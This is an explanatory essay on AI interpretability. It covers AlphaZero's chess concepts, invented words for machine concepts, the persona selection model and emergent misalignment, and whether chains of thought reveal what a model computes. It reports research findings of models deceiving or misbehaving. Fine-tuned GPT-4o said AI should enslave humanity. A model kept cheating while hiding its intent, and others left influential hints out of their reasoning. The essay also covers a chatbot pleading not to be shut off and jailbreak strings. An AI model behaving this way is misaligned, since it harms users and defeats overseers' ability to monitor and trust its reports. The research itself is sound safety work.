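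The novelty test is indirect because AlphaZero's network produced both sets of activations. Comparing them shows which patterns occur in grandmasters' games but not which ideas grandmasters have, since a player might know an idea well and seldom get the chance to use it.

### What four grandmasters learned

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four players who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

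| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

The published version gives the fourth player's last score as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 fits the percentages in both versions. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for that average. This looks too small, because whole-number changes with this mix of gains and losses can't produce a standard error below about 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice an error of that size.

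One grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four puzzles on a concept that combines small improvements in position with surprising sacrifices. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to that square. The pushed pawn weakens the defence of Black's king. In one line of play, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that loses without the pawn move.

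Players have long known how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. Knowing when to combine the two is new, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster may have learned this concept from examples, without a definition, as people learn to recognize a composer's style. People can therefore acquire a concept that they can't yet put into words.

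The experiment had no control group. The researchers acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, but they think this is less likely with players who always look for hidden ideas. A fairer test would have given some players solutions to unrelated puzzles from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the earlier version of the program.

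Some differences between how AlphaZero and people play may not come from concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero assumes an opponent who plays as well as it does, and that its training did not reward quick wins. Human players get tired, so they often choose a safe, simple position over a slightly better complicated one.

Still, this is the best evidence so far that a network trained without human examples can contain ideas that experts lack but can learn. The method can't show whether AlphaZero also uses ideas that people could never learn, because it discards concepts that it can't teach to another copy of the program and measures success by whether grandmasters improve.

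### New words for machine concepts

Grandmasters could learn from chess positions because AlphaZero used the same board they did. In other subjects, people may need a way to talk about an unfamiliar concept. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for this purpose.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that familiar labels mislead researchers. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model that was active in proportion to how positive a text was, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it detects something like "sentiment$_M$", M for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment. They concede that people could probably describe any machine concept in existing words, though at great length. They compare this to a language without the word "house", which would make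 conversations about houses very slow and would have no "houseboat" or "courthouse".

To make a new word, they add a token to a language model's vocabulary and give it its own list of numbers, $E_w$. They put the word in many prompts, each paired with a better and a worse reply, and adjust only those numbers until the model favours the better replies:

$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

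Here $x$ is the prompt containing the new word, $y_c$ is the better reply and $y_r$ is the worse one. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model comes to favour $y_c$. The model's own weights stay fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In two of their three experiments with Google's Gemma model, they used the method to teach the model human concepts. One new word made Gemma follow requests for long answers. Without the word, it never met the length requirements they tested. A second word made its answers more varied. When they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word greatly increased Gemma's chances.

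The third experiment tried to convey a concept from machine to human. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them. The researchers then trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that the word would mean "good" as Gemma judged it. When they asked for an extremely "good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused to provide a recipe, although they had not trained it on "not good". On average, Gemma scored the "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" answers 3.2.

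This experiment is a clever way to find out what a model rewards, but Gemma's standard for "good" is easy to describe in English. It favors rich language and penalizes refusals. The experiment shows that people can name and use a machine's standard before they have studied it, but not that the standard was unfamiliar to them.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) reports a stranger result from the same method. Researchers trained a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, its list included "lack". They call such a synonym "machine-only" if it is causally relevant to the model but makes little sense to people. People understand both single-sentence answers and the word "lack", so the strange part is the connection between them.

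### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues consider the harder case, in which no human concept is adequate. They write $M$ for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and $H$ for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are what remains:

$$X = M \setminus H$$

This definition covers both ways of lacking a concept. AlphaZero's new ideas would have belonged to $X$ until the grandmasters learned them. The paper states that the intended meaning is stronger, a concept that people are incapable of representing, but it also expresses the hope that people will eventually understand some of what is in $X$.

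Its formal argument compares the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. A network's state at any point in its calculation is given by its activations. Every set of states marks a possible distinction between the states inside the set and those outside. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or code, so someone could in principle number all the descriptions, starting with the shortest.

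Now suppose there are infinitely many states. We can build a new set by including state 1 if description 1 leaves it out, and excluding it otherwise, then doing the same for description 2 and state 2, and so on. The new set differs from what each description picks out by at least one state, so no description on the list can pick it out. The instructions for building the set are not on the list either, because they depend on what every description on the list means. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, and it shows that there are more distinctions than descriptions.

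Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so each has a finite number of states, $N$, and $2^N$ possible distinctions between them. Someone could describe any distinction by listing the states it includes, but most of these lists would be far too long to write.

The same is true of a thermometer. One that displays every tenth of a degree from 0.0 to 99.9 has 1,000 possible readings, and so $2^{1000}$ possible sets of readings, a number with 302 digits. With 26 letters and a space, fewer than one in $10^{157}$ of those sets could have a description of up to 100 characters. But a thermometer that beeps above 38 degrees uses only one of those sets, and "above 38" describes that set completely. The number of sets without short descriptions therefore doesn't show that the thermometer has alien concepts. The counting argument applies equally to the states of a human brain.

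Using Cantor's argument to look for xeno-representations has a further problem. Any distinction that a real network computes already has a finite description, made up of the network's code, its weights and the place in the calculation where the distinction appears. No real network therefore uses the indescribable sets in Cantor's argument. People might still lack a short description that means something to them, but counting can't show whether they do.

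Pierucci and colleagues accept part of this. They call a distinction a representation only if it tracks some regularity and the model uses it, and they leave the question of whether any representation lies outside $H$ to experiments.

The later parts of the paper catalogue possible xeno-representations, all hypothetical. One, the "echoid", would make words far apart in a text more likely to share some feature of their spelling. Pierucci and colleagues admit that people could describe this pattern completely. Another would make a model treat several apparently unrelated states as interchangeable. Pierucci and colleagues also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They agree that this midpoint, which a researcher can compute by averaging the activations for the two, matters only if the model responds to it in a stable way.

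### A biased sample

Pierucci and colleagues have a better argument. Researchers look for concepts with probes, which need labelled examples and so can't find a distinction that nobody thought to label. Years of this work have shown that networks contain many human concepts, but have revealed little about what else they contain.

Methods that don't begin with labels have a milder form of the same bias. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature that nobody expected, but researchers usually call the result a success only if they can name the feature. Anthropic's rater would have given a score of 0 both to a neuron with no function and to one with a precise but unfamiliar function.

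The bias is a reason to doubt that networks contain only human concepts, but not to believe that they contain many others. The obvious place to look for other concepts is in the parts of a network that people have failed to interpret, such as the 2 to 4% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B that Cammarata could not yet understand. But some of these may respond to ordinary concepts that nobody has recognized, and others may do nothing important.

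Xeno-representations might also be more common in systems that learn less from human language. An electronic nose records how a set of gas sensors responds to a smell over time. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a network trained on such recordings may learn stable distinctions that people can't perceive and have no words for. They are also concerned about AI agents trained to cooperate with one another. In earlier experiments that they cite, agents began with human language but drifted away from it when they were rewarded only for completing a task. But a message that people can't read can still express a concept they already have. If two agents use "zub zub" for a red box, people only need a translation to understand it.

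### Three signs of a candidate

Pierucci and colleagues would look for three signs that a model uses a concept people lack. Researchers should find the same internal pattern across many inputs. Changing the pattern should reliably change what the model then computes or does. And attempts to interpret the pattern should give weak or inconsistent answers, even though the pattern remains stable.

Suppose a direction in a model is active in some mathematical proofs, some pieces of music and some arguments between friends. One researcher labels it "reversal" and another "debt", but neither label lets them predict where it will be active next. Strengthening it, however, always makes the model revise its plans more often. The researchers could number the direction, measure it and use it to predict the model's behaviour without agreeing on what it means. Pierucci and colleagues call this designation,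 as opposed to interpretation. An invented word of the kind Hewitt and colleagues propose would also designate a concept before anyone understood it.

Pushing a network hard in any direction can disrupt its behaviour, so researchers should also try equally strong pushes in random directions as a control. They should choose what to measure before the final test and run that test on new data, because anyone who tries thousands of directions and outcomes will find some impressive effects by chance.

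Even a candidate with all three signs might only be something that nobody has understood yet. For example, the networks that multiply modulo a prime worked reliably, but their activity looked disordered until someone sorted the numbers by exponent. The third sign reflects the failure of today's researchers and methods, so one good idea could remove it.

Building on the chess study, researchers could show people hundreds of examples in which the unexplained pattern is active or inactive, then ask them to sort new ones. If people could do this, they would have learned at least part of the distinction, even if they couldn't define it. If they kept failing after long practice, while a separately trained network learned quickly from the same examples, that would be much better evidence that human minds are the obstacle, though not proof, since a better teacher might succeed.

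### Bats, closed minds and translation

Philosophers disagree about whether there could be concepts that people can never grasp. In his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Thomas Nagel argued that people could know everything about a bat's nervous system and still not know how the world seems to an animal that finds its way by echoes. Someone who imagines hanging upside down and making high-pitched calls to find insects learns only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Nagel concluded that there are probably facts that people can never state or comprehend, even though they can recognize that such facts exist.

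Nagel's argument is about experience, which a network may not have. Biologists can say quite well what a bat's echoes represent. The delay of an echo, for example, indicates the distance to a moth. So a mind can track things people can describe even if they can't imagine its experiences. To support xeno-representations, Nagel's argument would have to apply to what a system distinguishes in the world as well as how the world seems to it.

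In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, can't grasp the concept of an electron, but that doesn't make electrons any less real. McGinn thought people are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness.

Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, also believes that human thinking about consciousness has a built-in limitation, but he rejects the idea that people can't form the right concepts. He blames an ingrained habit of looking for metaphysical facts about the mind, a habit that an AI without our biology might never acquire. If he is right, an AI could think about consciousness very differently from people without having any concept that they lack.

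Closure is easier to believe in for monkeys than for people, because people can see what a monkey is missing but can't give an example of what they are missing themselves. Donald Davidson turned this difficulty into an argument in his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. Someone trying to interpret a stranger whose language nobody knows doesn't know what the stranger believes or what the words mean, and can't work out one without the other. The interpreter has to start by assuming that the stranger is right about most ordinary things, so that a word repeated whenever it rains probably has something to do with rain. If this never worked for any of the stranger's sounds, the interpreter would have no grounds for calling them a language. Davidson concluded that the idea of a scheme of concepts wholly beyond translation makes no sense.

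A language model is unlike that stranger because researchers have already identified parts of one that deal with Texas, rhymes and addition. Any untranslatable part would sit among many that people can translate. Davidson also discussed partial failures of translation. If a friend looks at a boat that you call a ketch and calls it a yawl, the friend has either misjudged the boat or uses the word differently. Davidson argued that no general rule can separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. But he thought that people could understand local differences against a background of agreement, and the more they agree on, the more clearly they can say where they differ.

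Davidson's argument does not rule out partial untranslatability, at least for the distinctions inside a network. His interpreter can only observe the stranger's behaviour, so the evidence that a sound means something is also evidence for a translation. Researchers can change a network's activations and observe the effects, so they could have good evidence that a pattern tracks something and affects later computation before they know how to translate it. A follower of Davidson could still refuse to call such a pattern a concept, since it may not belong to anything with beliefs or a language, but the pattern would still affect what the model does.

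This leaves open whether any failure to translate would be permanent. In a 1986 book, Nagel replied to Davidson by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could talk to adults about many things, but they could not understand Gödel's theorem, and a philosopher among them who declared that nothing lay beyond their concepts would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason why other beings couldn't exceed ordinary adults in the same way. His reply shows that permanent limits are possible, but adults, unlike the people he imagined, can use mathematics and computers to work with ideas that they can't hold in their heads at once.

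## Can a language model be understood in human psychological terms?

People predict one another well without knowing anything about neurons. Someone who asks a colleague to post a letter expects it to reach a postbox because they assume the colleague understood the request and wants to help. Such explanations might also work for a language model, even if nobody can translate some of its internal patterns.

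### Predicting by beliefs and goals

Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given what it has had the chance to learn, and which goals it ought to have, given its needs or purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would best achieve those goals if those beliefs were true. Dennett thought that a system really has beliefs if this method reliably predicts its behavior, whatever the system is made of.

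The method doesn't require the system to be human. Deep Blue's opponents could expect it to take an undefended queen, because its builders had given it the goal of winning and it knew where every piece was. The method fails when a system isn't rational, or when we are wrong about its goals or what it knows. We are more likely to be wrong about a learned system's goals, because training doesn't produce a list of them.

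It isn't clear whether beliefs should be ascribed to a language model or to the speakers whose text it continues. A base model will continue a geologist's lecture by describing an Earth billions of years old, and a creationist's sermon by describing one a few thousand years old. If we ascribe either belief to the model, we can predict only one of these texts, but we can predict both if we ascribe a different belief to each speaker.

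### Role play

In *Role play with large language models*, a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. People can then say that the character "knows" or "wants" something without saying the same of the network.

"Role Play with Large Language Models" uses the game of twenty questions to show how a chatbot playing a character differs from a human actor. A chatbot claims to have thought of an object, answers some questions about it, and then says it is a pencil. If the user regenerates the last reply, the object may be a coin, which fits the earlier answers just as well. The chatbot never picked one object at the start, as a person would have. Similarly, it never settles on one exact character. At any point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new token rules some of them out.

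A chatbot that begs its user not to switch it off may be continuing a familiar kind of story. Shanahan and his co-authors warned that such a character could still do real harm if it had access to someone's email. But they wrote that it was "role play all the way down", with no schemer choosing the characters to serve its own agenda.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea into an account of how training changes a chatbot. All three work at Anthropic, and they don't claim the idea is original.

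On this account, a model in pretraining has to keep track of what the people in a story or a forum argument believe and want in order to predict the next line. It therefore learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" selects and refines one of these characters. To predict how the finished system will behave, people should ask what the Assistant would do.

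*The persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the reply that training reinforces, and $c$ is a possible character, then

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 99% chance of being helpful and a 1% chance of being malicious. A helpful character slips an unrequested security flaw into its code 2% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Training on one flawed example raises the probability of malice from 1% to 20%. A second raises it to 86%, and a third to 99%.

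If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it, and the probability of malice would have stayed at 1%. This fits the results of inoculation prompting, in which researchers reword the training prompts to request the bad behaviour. The model still learns the behaviour but doesn't become malicious more generally.

Some odd behaviour also makes sense if the Assistant is a character assembled from human writing. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's hidden reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing a secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", the standard example of a mad AI's goal. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that Claude's later training encouraged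 that goal, but the pretraining text contains many stories about it.

### The shoggoth behind the mask

An older and much less reassuring view of language models appears in a popular cartoon, which shows the model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, holding up a small smiling mask that represents the Assistant. On this view, the underlying model is an agent with its own, possibly inscrutable, goals, and it plays the Assistant only while this serves them. Knowing the Assistant's character would then help people predict the system no more than knowing Hamlet helps them predict what an actor will do after the play.

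At the other extreme, Marks and colleagues describe the model as something like an operating system that runs a simulation containing the Assistant but, like the laws of physics, has no goals.

They also describe positions in between. A model might learn a simple mechanism, a "router", that chooses which character to play. If developers trained a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a character who knows about them and lies. Or it could normally play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then deceive its users although neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the Olympics and Alice is never asked. Someone who studied only the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

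A second human-like character might also be playing the Assistant and sometimes distorting the part. Or the model might be writing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt without having planned to. Human psychology would still be useful in both cases, but people would have to apply it to the actor or the author as well as to the Assistant.

### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

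In an influential 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 programming requests paired with code containing security flaws. Nature Asia reports that the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for instance, it replied that AI should enslave humanity. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment.

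*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't arise when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational. So the flaws alone weren't enough to cause the effect; it also depended on what they implied about whoever was supplying them, as the persona selection model predicts.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They reproduced the result and found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a similar effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

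The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after the bad training, strengthened each one separately in the original model, and kept the ten that most affected misalignment. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

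OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes a feature that the bad training had weakened. The feature is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation, and restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every model tested. The bad training had therefore weakened the usual Assistant character as well as strengthening a villain character.

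These results support the persona selection model's central claim, that later training draws on characters the model has already learned, but not a literal reading of its formula. If training simply added up evidence, 6,000 flawed examples should have made the model malicious in nearly all its answers, instead of a fifth of them. A few good examples should also have made little difference afterwards, but Wang's team restored good behaviour with only 120 samples of secure code. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the literal reading too strong.

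### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for a character trait directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how they compute a persona vector, a direction in activation space that represents a trait such as "evil". They collect a model's activations while it displays the trait and while it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

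Adding a trait's vector to a language model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, found that movement along these vectors also predicts how fine-tuning will change a model's personality.

A related direction measures how much a model is behaving like an AI assistant. Marks and colleagues report that it already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that emotions are as easy to read from the activations of base models as from those of models trained for conversation.

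These findings show that human psychological concepts are present in the models and affect their behaviour. Other things may also affect it, but researchers could miss them because they start from a trait they can describe. Marks and colleagues similarly acknowledge that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those learned later, so researchers may be overestimating how much of the Assistant comes from familiar characters.

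### Does the villain hold together?

Several teams tested this explanation in 2026, with mixed results. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the OpenAI analysis on four open models. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time. In Gemma 3, a Google model, strengthening one feature for a harmful persona produced misaligned answers 62% of the time without any harmful training. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never did.

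They then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated such features most strongly. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. Surprisingly, fine-tuning on these documents mostly made the models incoherent rather than coherently misaligned. But when a language model turned the same material into questions and answers, models trained on these gave misaligned answers up to 10% of the time, compared with about 4% when the material came from random documents.

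One interpretation is that the villain already exists in the model, and that training has to connect it to the role of the Assistant. Training on a villainous answer to a user's question would make this connection in a way that training on another villain's story would not. The experiment can't yet rule out that some other property of text written by a language model explains the result.

Other results suggest the misaligned persona is not one consistent character. For *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on different kinds of harmful data. They gave each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI, and asked 150 times which it resembled.

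| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The last three behaved harmfully but always identified themselves as aligned. A malicious person might also lie about being malicious, so this doesn't refute the persona selection model. But when the model trained on insecure code had to say which of two answers it would be more likely to give, it chose its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless and only 14% of the time if it was harmful. A preliminary look at the activations suggested that the models represent their harmful behaviour and their description of themselves separately. We expect the two to be connected in a person, because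 even a liar knows what they are hiding.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that the bad training also damages a model's ability to play characters. They had models play 100 different people while answering a questionnaire about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme answers 19% of the time before training on insecure code and 73% of the time afterward, and its characters contradicted themselves more often. However, training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so fine-tuning in general caused much of the damage. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

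*Persona corruption and role miscasting in emergent misalignment*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes two possible effects of narrow training. The training could make every character the model plays behave worse, or it could make a bad character appear in more situations. Marks and colleagues describe something close to the second. The first would make human psychology less useful, since there would be no particular bad character to understand.

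Some explanations of emergent misalignment don't involve characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions one in which the training makes a model follow instructions more readily and perceive hostile intent in them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that studies describing misalignment in human terms often rely on vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few causal tests. Many results on emergent misalignment do depend on a small set of open-ended questions and on another language model to judge the answers.

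### Mistakes that no person would make

Language models also behave in ways that fit no human character. Models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out in its chain of thought that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologized and changed its answer. Claude Opus 4.5 received a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets and replied with many lines of code, whereas a person would have asked what the user meant.

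Marks and colleagues argue that such mistakes don't count against the persona selection model. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know any better. In both cases the author is still trying to portray the character, which might not be true if, for example, the number were part of a coded message to readers. They think most of the models' strange errors resemble the first two cases. In the last example, the model probably took the message for part of a program and continued the program instead of playing the Assistant.

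This defence is reasonable, but it limits the persona selection model to predicting what the Assistant is trying to do, not how well it will do it. People normally infer one ability from another, and would trust anyone who can prove theorems to compare two decimals. They can't make that inference with a language model, so they need to test each ability separately. The defence also makes the persona selection model harder to refute, because its supporters can explain any strange behaviour by saying that the language model is playing a good character badly.

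Adversarial prompts are harder to describe in human terms. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to find strings of near-gibberish that made the models comply with harmful requests. No plausible character would find such a string persuasive. Marks and colleagues compare this to getting the author drunk, which changes what the character does without giving the character a reason. If that comparison is right, an engineer trying to prevent these attacks needs to understand both the Assistant and the network that produces it.

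### What would tell the views apart

The shoggoth view is difficult to test with ordinary conversations, since a good enough actor would behave just like the Assistant. But the views differ about less ordinary situations:

| Situation | If the character explains the behaviour | If an underlying agent plays the character |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes text outside a conversation | The text continues whatever kind of document it appears to be | The text may favour the agent's goals |
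| The model plays many characters | Their goals differ | They may all serve one hidden goal |
| The Assistant deceives someone | The activations resemble those for liars in stories | The activations may look nothing like human deception |
| The agent could gain by dropping the act | The Assistant acts in character | The Assistant may suddenly act out of character |

Marks and colleagues report some evidence on the first of these. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual conversation format, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model might. They found no sign there of an agent with goals of its own.

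In another experiment, which was less clear, researchers wrote a user's message proposing to toss a coin. Heads meant that Claude would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant that it would write a program to poison a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task Claude prefers, while its base model usually gave the two results about equal chances.

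A pure simulator should have made the coin fair, because the user was tossing it. On the shoggoth view, the underlying model has preferences of its own. But the preferences here were the Assistant's, which are easy to understand, so the character's traits may have leaked into the rest of the text. Clément Dumas favours something like this explanation, and suggests in *Clement Dumas's Shortform* that the mask (the Assistant character) has some power over the shoggoth (the underlying model).

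The evidence so far favours the character view for most of what chatbots do, but it comes from models that learned mainly from human text. AlphaZero learned to pursue a goal from rewards alone, without any human character to imitate. Marks and colleagues accept that much more training by reward could give language models goals of this kind, and Pachocki expects it to weaken the values that models take from text. Marks and colleagues had the impression that the persona selection model didn't become less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they didn't measure this. Researchers could do so by repeating the coin test at several stages of reward training. If the results began to favour outcomes that neither the user nor the Assistant had any reason to want, that would be evidence for the shoggoth view.

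## Can a model tell people what it is computing?

The simplest way to learn why a character like Claude's Assistant did something is to ask it. It will answer fluently, but the answer is useful only if it depends on what happened inside the network. Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but researchers found no sign that it had used this method.

People make the same sort of mistake about themselves. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12% of the time, although all four were identical. None of them gave position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it. In another experiment, memorizing pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" doubled how often students later gave a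 related answer, such as Tide when asked to name a detergent. The students said they named Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought people often infer why they acted from common-sense ideas about what causes such behaviour. Outsiders who knew only the situation gave much the same reasons as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people do know private facts about themselves, such as what they are attending to. But a person's account of their own mind is good evidence of inside knowledge only if an outsider could not have guessed it, and the same standard works for a model's account of itself.

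### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought has an advantage over an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use it to reach the answer. A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On an easier problem it can do the important work within the layers, so the text may omit the real reason for the answer.

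*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested whether models' chains of thought mention hints that influence their answers. Researchers gave a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. They also corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

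The researchers then trained a model on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that would earn a reward. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six versions of this experiment it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These tests can make chains of thought look less informative than they are on harder tasks, because a model can copy a hint without writing out its reasoning. In two other 2025 studies, the evaluation organisation METR and a team at Google DeepMind used tasks that a model could not do without writing out its reasoning, and the text was much more informative. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, whether the text gives the real reasons, from monitorability, whether a reader can learn what they need to know from it. For example, a chain of thought can omit much of a model's reasoning and still reveal that the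 model is planning to delete someone's files.

How well people can monitor a model depends on how developers design and train it. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI had already found that when its researchers penalized a model for writing about its intention to cheat, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

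OpenAI stated in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. It describes preserving monitorability as a core goal of its research.

Astra also uses a looped transformer, which can send activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. This lets it do more calculation without writing more text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. They were not necessarily alarmed that the loops made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts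 the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

### Planting a thought

People can check a model's answer to "What are you thinking about?" only if they know the correct answer. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addressed this problem by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything.

He found the direction for a concept by recording the model's activations as it prepared to talk about one word, then subtracting the average for many other words. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added the direction to its activations. When he added a direction for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting.

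The model had to report noticing something before it named the concept. A strong push towards "bread" makes a model write about bread, and it could then conclude from its own words, as an outsider could, that someone had planted the idea. A model that reports a thought before it has written anything relevant can't have inferred the thought from its own text.

Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 control trials with nothing added, it never claimed to detect a thought. It didn't notice weaker pushes, and stronger ones made its replies garbled or confused. So Claude sometimes had access to a fact about its activations that the conversation didn't contain. But the planted thoughts were unlike anything that arises naturally, so the test doesn't show how well a model can report its ordinary reasoning.

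A simpler explanation is that the push disturbs the model and makes it more likely to answer "yes" to anything. The same push then makes it name the concept. Victor Godet found that smaller models, when pushed, also began to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was plainly "no". Lindsey had tried unrelated questions on Claude and did not see this bias, so it can't easily explain his result. But it is a serious problem for anyone who repeats the test on a small model.

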